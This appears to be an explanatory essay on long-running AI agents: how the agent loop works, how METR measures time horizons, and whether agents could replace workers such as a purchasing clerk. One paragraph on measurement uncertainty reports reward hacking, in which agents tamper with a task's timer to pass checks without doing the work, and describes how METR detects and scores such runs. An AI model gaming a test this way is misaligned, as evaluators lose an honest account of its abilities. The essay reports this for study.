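# AI agents that work for weeks or months, and what they would still need to replace human workers

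## Long-running agents, and what replacing a worker means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Most agents work for minutes or hours on a single request. A long-running agent pursues one goal, or holds one role, for weeks or months with little help from people. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes hosting services that Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now sell for such agents.

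Agents that can work for weeks or months might do whole jobs instead of pieces of them. People disagree about whether they can, partly because they use the same words to mean different things. "Long" can describe a task, a run or a career, and "replace" can mean anything from speeding a worker up to doing the job without one. The jobs discussed here are those people do at a computer, since robots and manual labour raise separate problems.

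### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs other software to open a file or send an e-mail. Engineers call this software the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop works for office tasks. Suppose a manager types, "Find out which of our orders are late, and ask the suppliers when they will ship."

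1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools (here a database query and an e-mail program) and the manager's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "query the order database for deliveries past their due date".
3. The harness runs the query and adds the result, say three late orders, to the end of the prompt.
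4. The harness sends the whole of this longer prompt to the model. With the three orders now in its input, the model produces another tool call: an e-mail to the first supplier.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That message goes to the manager, and the agent stops.

An agent's closing message is often the least important part of its output. In Bolin's case the main product is the code the agent changed along the way, and here it is three e-mails.

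Codex treats each call to the model as independent, so the harness must resend the full history each time. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the 200th call contains 200,000 tokens, and the 200 calls together contain about 20 million. Codex avoids most of the extra computation by reusing earlier work on the beginning of the prompt, but this only works while that part stays exactly the same.

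Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The harness must then replace older text with a summary (compaction) or rely on files outside the window (external memory).

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the system that decides when the model runs, what it reads and what it may do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the harness from two other components: the session, a log of everything that has happened in the run, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files. The session can be far larger than the context window, and at any moment the model works from the part of it that the harness has provided.

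An agent can also hand work to subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as a separate instance of the model with its own context window. It starts without the history of the main conversation, does one piece of work and returns only the result. If five suppliers each send a forty-page offer, five subagents can read one each at the same time and return a few lines on price, delivery date and unusual terms. This adds a paragraph or two to the main agent's context window instead of two hundred pages. But anything a subagent leaves out of its summary never reaches the main agent. Subagents also use their own tokens and cannot communicate with one another, so Anthropic advises against them when each step needs the full output of the last.

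### Three durations

The best-known measure in this field is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a human expert would need, where the expert has the right skills but little knowledge of the particular project, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR estimates the time horizon from agents' results on a collection of mostly software tasks.

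The time horizon measures how hard a task is, while run time is how long an agent works by the clock. METR warns readers against confusing the two, which can be far apart.

Take a program that calculates stock levels and has to move to a new database. Each repair exposes another fault, and the new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A skilled programmer needs 40 hours. An agent does it in two. The time horizon that matters is 40 hours, while the run time is two. (The factor of twenty is illustrative. METR finds agents typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps: they often write code in one go and have less to look up.)

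Suppose an agent copies figures from scanned delivery notes into a spreadsheet, taking 20 seconds for each note where a person needs a minute. Working day and night for 30 days, it gets through 129,600 notes, which would have taken a person 2,160 hours, or 54 forty-hour weeks. The agent saves more than a year of labour in a month, yet the work never requires a time horizon above one minute. METR likewise treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A hundred agents could split the delivery notes and finish the spreadsheet in about seven hours, but the database move can't be divided up that way.

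The third duration is tenure, or how long someone holds a role. A clerk may have been in the same post for six years, though each of her tasks is much shorter, and in that time she has learned which suppliers exaggerate and whom to call in the warehouse. Tenure also differs from run time. An agent in her post might work for only a few minutes in each hour, because much of purchasing is waiting for other people. If the company started a fresh agent every morning with no record of the day before, it could have an agent in the post for a year, but each of the 250 working days would begin without anything learned on the earlier ones.

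Osmani divides what engineers mean by "long-running" in nearly the same way. He attributes long chains of dependent reasoning mostly to the quality of the model, and long execution mostly to the harness. His third category, persistent agency, is closest to tenure: the agent has an identity that outlives any one task and accumulates memory. Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others. For example, a better model may handle a harder task and still lose everything when its process crashes. Nijkamp and colleagues write that work spanning days or weeks outlasts any context window, any single computer process, and any person's ability to keep paying attention.

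As of late 2026, the strongest agents can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's report on METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). They do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that worked under human direction on well-defined tasks of up to a few days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

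### Task, project, job and occupation

METR uses "task" to mean a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, such as comparing three quotes for the same part. A project is a set of interdependent tasks that lead to a single result, such as moving a company's purchasing records to new software, and it ends when that result is reached. A job is the bundle of duties that one employer gives to one person, including unwritten duties and unforeseen problems, and it doesn't end when a particular result is reached.

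An occupation groups similar jobs across many employers. O*NET OnLine's *Procurement Clerks*, part of the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 18 tasks for this occupation and ten job titles that people in it report, from purchasing clerk to warehouse clerk. About 61,900 people worked in the occupation in the United States in 2024, and few of them are likely to do all 18 tasks. An agent that can do 15 of the tasks might therefore replace a clerk whose employer never asks for the other three, but fail to replace one whose job includes them.

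### A purchasing clerk's month

The example below follows one such clerk at a fictional company of about eighty people that makes kitchen equipment for restaurants. The times are also fictional, but the duties follow O*NET's list closely. The everyday duties recur about as often as in Voorhees Center's *Procurement Clerks*, a summary of O*NET data from 2022, in which clerks prepare purchase orders several times a day and check suppliers' bills daily. The example leaves out one O*NET task, inspecting goods on arrival, because it is physical and this company's warehouse staff do it.

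| Duty | Working time, each | Start to finish | How often | Other people it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn internal requests into purchase orders | 10 minutes | Same day | Several times a day | Usually none |
| Ask for quotes and wait for suppliers | 10 minutes | 2 to 14 days | Most days | Suppliers |
| Compare quotes and choose one | 1 hour | Same day | Daily | None |
| Match invoices to orders and delivery records | 5 minutes | Same day | Many times a day | None |
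| Answer colleagues' questions about orders | 5 minutes | Same day | Several times a day | Colleagues |
| Chase a late delivery | 90 minutes, in pieces | 1 to 3 weeks | Twice a week | Supplier, carrier, production planner |
| Resolve a disputed invoice | 3 hours, in pieces | Up to 6 weeks | Three times a month | Supplier, warehouse, finance office |
| Find and vet a new supplier | 12 hours | 3 to 4 weeks | A few times a year | Supplier, quality engineer |
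| Write the month-end spending report | 8 hours | 2 days | Monthly | None |
| Remember and apply the manager's preferences | No separate time | As long as the manager stays | In nearly every order | The manager |

Only two of these duties, vetting a supplier and writing the monthly report, are long in the sense a time horizon measures. Both take less than the working week that the strongest agents can now manage. Waiting for quotes, chasing deliveries and settling disputes are long only in calendar time. A dispute might begin when a supplier bills for 500 hinges and the warehouse has counted 480. The clerk writes to the supplier, asks the warehouse for its count, has the finance office hold the payment, and then does nothing about it for nine days. When the supplier answers, she has to pick up where she left off, perhaps after a second delivery has arrived and changed the numbers.

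Every duty in the table recurs, although the clerk vets suppliers so rarely that she may have to look up how she did it last time. Six of the ten duties depend on other people, which fits the occupation as a whole. In O*NET OnLine's survey, every respondent used e-mail daily and 94% spoke on the telephone daily.

The last duty differs from the others because no one could set it as a task. The manager will pay extra for delivery before a Thursday, distrusts one supplier after a bad batch of steel, and wants to hear about any price rise above 5% before the order goes out. An order that ignores these preferences is a bad order, but he has never written them down. The clerk learned them over her first year by making mistakes.

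### What counts as substitution

Substitution means that an employer gets the same work done with an agent in place of a worker, at no greater total cost. "The same work" covers everything in the job that the employer still wants, to the same standard. A company that brings in an agent but stops vetting new suppliers is getting less work done. "In place of a worker" means that the worker's post is gone and the remaining duties have not passed to colleagues without being counted. "Total cost" includes the agent's fees, the time people spend supervising and correcting it, and the damage from mistakes they miss.

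Two other outcomes are often mistaken for substitution. In the first, the agent makes the worker more productive, and she keeps her job. The clerk lets it match invoices and draft purchase orders, which saves her ten hours a week to spend on disputes or on getting better prices.

In the second, a team shrinks. Say a larger company employs five purchasing clerks, and agents take over a fifth of each clerk's work. Four clerks can now do what five did, so the company lets one go or doesn't replace the next one who leaves. The remaining four take on the fifth clerk's disputes and telephone calls, so a job disappears even though no agent can do any clerk's whole job. This is no comfort to the person who loses the job, but it requires far less of the technology than substitution does. The kitchen-equipment company can't shrink its team this way because it has only one clerk.

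Whether an agent meets the cost condition can depend on how much of a manager's time it takes, as a rough example shows. The median procurement clerk in the United States earned $48,510 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine. Suppose that an agent costs $20,000 a year in fees, that the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, and that the cost of the agent's mistakes roughly equals the cost of the clerk's benefits. If the manager spends five hours a week answering the agent's questions and checking its orders, the agent costs $35,600 a year and the company saves money. At twelve hours a week, it costs $57,440, and keeping the clerk would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at a little over nine hours a week.

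## Three views of what stands between long-running agents and whole jobs

Researchers and forecasters disagree about what agents still need before they can take over a job like the purchasing clerk's. Some think agents mainly need to handle longer tasks, and expect them to do so soon. Others think an agent must learn from its own work, as the clerk did in her first year. Still others think people will keep parts of most jobs for a long time, however capable agents become.

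### The task-length view

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that chatbots would develop into a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much as it would a new employee working from home. He based this prediction on adding up trends. The abstract of his talk that September (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024) puts the growth in computing power at about half an order of magnitude a year, and the gain from better algorithms at about the same. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so the two together multiply to about a factor of ten each year.

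Aschenbrenner also counted on what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He expected three of them to turn a chatbot into a worker: a context window large enough to brief the model on a job, more computation for reasoning, and full use of a computer. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He thought another jump of that size would make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the mental work people do) "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

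METR's time horizon later gave forecasters something better to extrapolate than a comparison with schoolchildren. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, reports that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to about three and a half. Its author thought at least one of three things had to be true: agents could master the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace was temporary, or AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. The author guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

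If the horizon is 40 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach H hours in 3.6 × log₂(H/40) months.

- A work month is 167 hours, or 4.2 times the present horizon. That takes 2.06 doublings, or a little over 7 months, which means the middle of 2027.
- A work year is 2,000 hours, or 50 times the present horizon. That takes 5.64 doublings, or about 20 months, which means the summer of 2028.

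These dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon were 20 hours, both would slip by one doubling, or 3.6 months. Even if it were a hundred times shorter than METR's figure, they would slip by only two years. A longer doubling time lengthens the whole wait. At the older rate of seven months, the horizon would reach a work year in early 2030.

The best argument that an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could replace the clerk treats her whole year of work as one long task, since none of her individual duties takes anywhere near that long. METR measures tasks against a person who has the right skills but little local knowledge. If that person ran purchasing for a year, they would have to learn which supplier to distrust and when the manager will pay for faster delivery. An agent that got equally good results would have had to learn the same things, so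 on this argument, an agent with a long enough horizon can learn the job.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a time horizon of three years at 80% success. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he cut the requirement to one year, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The requirement fell by two-thirds in a few months, which shows that it is a judgment call. Later in the year, the group gave more weight to how much agents speed up programmers, partly because it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

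The group's newest forecast relies mostly on evidence from inside Anthropic. In November METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence METR relied on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, still called the report the biggest reason they changed their minds. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November.

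All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In this view, agents take over AI research first and then build the systems that can do everyone else's work, so the purchasing clerk could lose her job to a system that no human engineer designed for purchasing.

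OpenAI is working towards a similar goal. Having announced its research intern, it now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he thought the field was close to "models capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do". He added that people should stay in charge and set the goals. According to OpenAI, people currently also judge which ideas and results to pursue.

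### The learning view

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and in a June 2025 essay published there he explained why he expected AGI somewhat later than many of his guests did. He argued that large companies made modest use of language models because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them, not because managers were too stodgy, as was commonly said. He had tried to get such work from the models himself, probably spending over a hundred hours building small tools to help with his post-production work.

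He thought agents lacked continual learning, the ability to improve from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. When the manager corrects an agent's purchase order, the correction goes into the context window, and perhaps into a file of notes, but the model doesn't change. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

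Some of what the clerk knows could be kept in notes. The manager can write down that he distrusts a certain steel supplier. He is much less likely to write down how the clerk can tell from an e-mail that a promised date won't hold, since she may not know herself. If Patel is right, an agent in her job would be only a little better in its twelfth month than in its first, even if it could handle a very long task.

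Patel develops the argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), which describes a chain of suppliers that build practice environments for AI companies. Models use these to rehearse tasks such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make this rehearsal pointless, or they won't, and AGI isn't imminent.

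He didn't expect a sudden breakthrough in continual learning. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers were still improving five years later. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

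Patel has since shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects automated research to produce AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, and what that progress implied for AI research.

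Patel (2026) still thinks that today's agents lack something basic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he told a reader that he had spent a year and a half arguing that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His new forecast therefore implies that automated AI research will, within a few years, supply what today's agents lack.

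The case for the learning view doesn't depend on Patel's dates. If the view is right, agents should do well on work that a skilled outsider could finish from a written brief, and much worse on work that depends mainly on experience within the organization. Longer horizons alone would then let agents do more of the first kind of work, but employers would still want people with that experience.

### The bundle view

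In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They predict that its "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay by Second Thoughts. In his slides, Narayanan says that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that AI automates tasks, not jobs. He also names several sources of delay, including the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, and the changes that organisations, laws and norms must go through.

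Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), tests the idea on software engineering, where AI is furthest along and faces few regulatory barriers. They reason that if jobs survive there, most other professions should be even safer. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it. AI has reduced the work in the second layer, but writing code was only part of the job. In the studies they cite, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. In another study, of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

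Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to shrink the other two layers, deciding and delivery, next, and they give a different reason for each. They argue that once every company can delegate a certain decision to an agent, making that decision well no longer gives any of them an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps growing more complex. Delivery still needs people partly because today's agents are too unreliable to ship critical code unchecked. That may change, but societies can also choose to hold people accountable through norms, law and policy, even after agents become reliable. An engineer must also understand the system to decide well or answer for a result, and an agent can't save her the time that takes.

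They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. AI has already shrunk most of the middle layer, so making the rest instant and perfect would change little. They don't expect mass layoffs when AI passes some threshold of ability, and think cheaper software might even raise the demand for engineers. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes the related economic argument that many jobs survive because firms buy bundles of tasks rather than isolated ones.

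How much this should reassure the purchasing clerk depends on which layers her job contains. An agent could draft her orders, match her invoices and write the month-end report. Somebody would still have to decide whether a cheap supplier is worth the late deliveries, and explain to the finance office why the company paid for 20 hinges that never came. The clerk keeps her job if that work falls to her, but it could just as well fall to her manager. Narayanan and Kapoor note that US statistics separate software engineers from programmers, who mainly carry out other people's decisions, and that programming jobs have been declining for years. A clerk whose work is mostly of that kind is closer to the programmer.

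### Where the views agree

These writers disagree much less about the present than about the next few years. None thinks today's agents can take over all white-collar work. OpenAI still relies on people to direct its research, Patel says the models can't yet learn as workers do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for people at the start and end of the work. They agree that agents will take over much more of the execution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to do "most of the cognitive heavy lifting" in software.

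Even on dates, forecasters can be closer than they seem. Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, for what Patel thought would be a debate. They disagreed most about whether an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

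### When AI might do whole jobs

The broadest survey gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two requirements:

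- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people do.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%.

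| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (company goal) |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
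| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic and social effects | Over decades |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the milestones. OpenAI's goal concerns a single occupation, while the survey's definition covers every office job. None of these is a forecast of substitution as defined earlier. A system that did the clerk's work at five times her cost would meet the survey's second requirement, but no sensible employer would replace her with it. A system could also meet the first requirement while failing at a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, and those could be the tasks for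 which the employer still needs a person.

Timing accounts for some of the rest, because the survey closed six months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic. The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

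### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute is about whether agents will gain the other abilities they need as their task horizons grow. No agent can finish a year-long task if its mistakes pile up faster than it repairs them, if it forgets in June what it decided in March, or if a crash erases its progress. A defender of the task-length view can reply that an agent with a year-long horizon has, by definition, overcome these problems, but we can't infer from this whether the present trend will get agents that far or stall on one of them.

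The views differ most clearly on learning. Aschenbrenner thought a large context window would let a company brief a model on a job, while Patel argues that no briefing can replace practice. *METR Time Horizons* also counts continual learning as an open problem, and says that solving it could speed up progress further. The forecasts for 2027 assume that automated researchers will solve whatever human researchers have not. But a computer can check many of the results of AI research, while a bad choice of supplier may take a year to show. Fast progress in AI research therefore need not mean equally fast progress in work like choosing suppliers.

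Whether agents can take over making decisions and answering for results depends partly on what people will allow. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Pachocki wants people in charge, though he expects far more from agents than they do. Employment depends heavily on whether each person oversees three agents or three hundred. The more supervision an agent needs, the more it costs to use.

Competition could push companies to replace workers sooner. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on the AI jobs debate, Tawil places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and contrasts them with "the alarmed", who worry that AI-first businesses could speed up layoffs. Such businesses start out with agents, so they don't have to take existing jobs apart.

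Finally, every date calculated from a time horizon assumes that results on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they don't, because internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, and OpenAI's horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons were shorter but grew at the predicted rate, they would still reach a work year around 2030. Slower growth would delay that date much more.

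## Do measured time horizons carry over to real work?

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon on test tasks could do about 40 hours of ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have since published figures on agents doing real work inside the companies, where they often fail at tasks that take a person a few hours or less. Some of this gap comes from how each group counts hours and successes, but the rest would matter to any employer who wanted to replace a worker.

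### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person from one second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores the result in each case.

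METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If two programmers succeed in 6 and 10 hours, the task counts as 7.7 hours long. The first study used more than 800 timed attempts, and its researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had none.

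Agents then try the same tasks without human help. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, up to a limit on time and tokens, and records whether each run succeeded. Last, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success.

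Take an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6.

- An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task must be about five times shorter than 40 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 8 hours.
- A 160-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon. The right-hand side is −1.2, and the chance of success is 23%.
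- A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 7.7 doublings. The 99% horizon is about 12 minutes.

The first of these results is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The last is only what the formula implies. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Employers still care about high reliability, since a purchasing clerk who placed the wrong order for half of all requests would soon be fired.

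An agent with an even chance of success on tasks of a given length may also succeed reliably on some of them and fail reliably on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps employers, because managers can learn not to assign an agent the tasks it always fails. They still have to check its work on tasks where the result varies from one run to the next.

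### From two hours to a working week

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. A month later it added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Simple extrapolation of that trend suggested that the horizon would reach one work month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

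Agents have improved faster than that. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, with more long ones and without some flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set, and the results generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The same month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40 hours. Seven weeks later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

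| METR result | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. Faisal got the figure for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and the doubling time of 3.6 months from the news site The Information. METR had added tasks that take people far longer than any in the earlier set, which had become too easy for the best agents. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the old tasks could not reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours.

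### How exact the numbers are

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and harder tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the top of that range is about 13 months of progress ahead of the bottom. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted at the time that people should take the warnings about measurement noise seriously.

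With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR once made a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that fixing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

Longer tasks help with this problem but make it harder to measure how long humans take. Few people will spend a month on a test task so that METR can time them, and a decent average would require several people. Human times in the new set are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that even in METR's previous set, 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

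Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent is reward hacking when it satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the timer used to check whether its program got faster. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Its time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference equivalent to 17 months of progress at the current rate.

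Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 tested METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, keeping it the same for all models. They also accounted for correlation between results on similar tasks.

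Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. Difficulty rose steadily with the time tasks take humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This doesn't undermine recent progress, which took place well above the flat stretch, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But it does make extrapolation riskier, because another flat stretch, or a steep one, could lie between a work week and a work year, where METR has few tasks or none.

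The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how errors in the human times would affect the horizons. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out people who tried and failed, though in the first study only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer succeeded. Taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ in speed, and a systematic error as large as those differences would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

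The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth from model to model unchanged.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate of time horizons, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. Those tasks would then take a typical expert longer than METR's figures suggest, and the newest agents would be better than they look.

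This kind of bias may already have shown up in another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repairs to open-source software. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the difference came from the human times, which were estimates of how long each repair would take someone who already maintained the software. These estimates may have been too low for the easier repairs, which would shorten the measured horizons of weaker models and make progress look faster.

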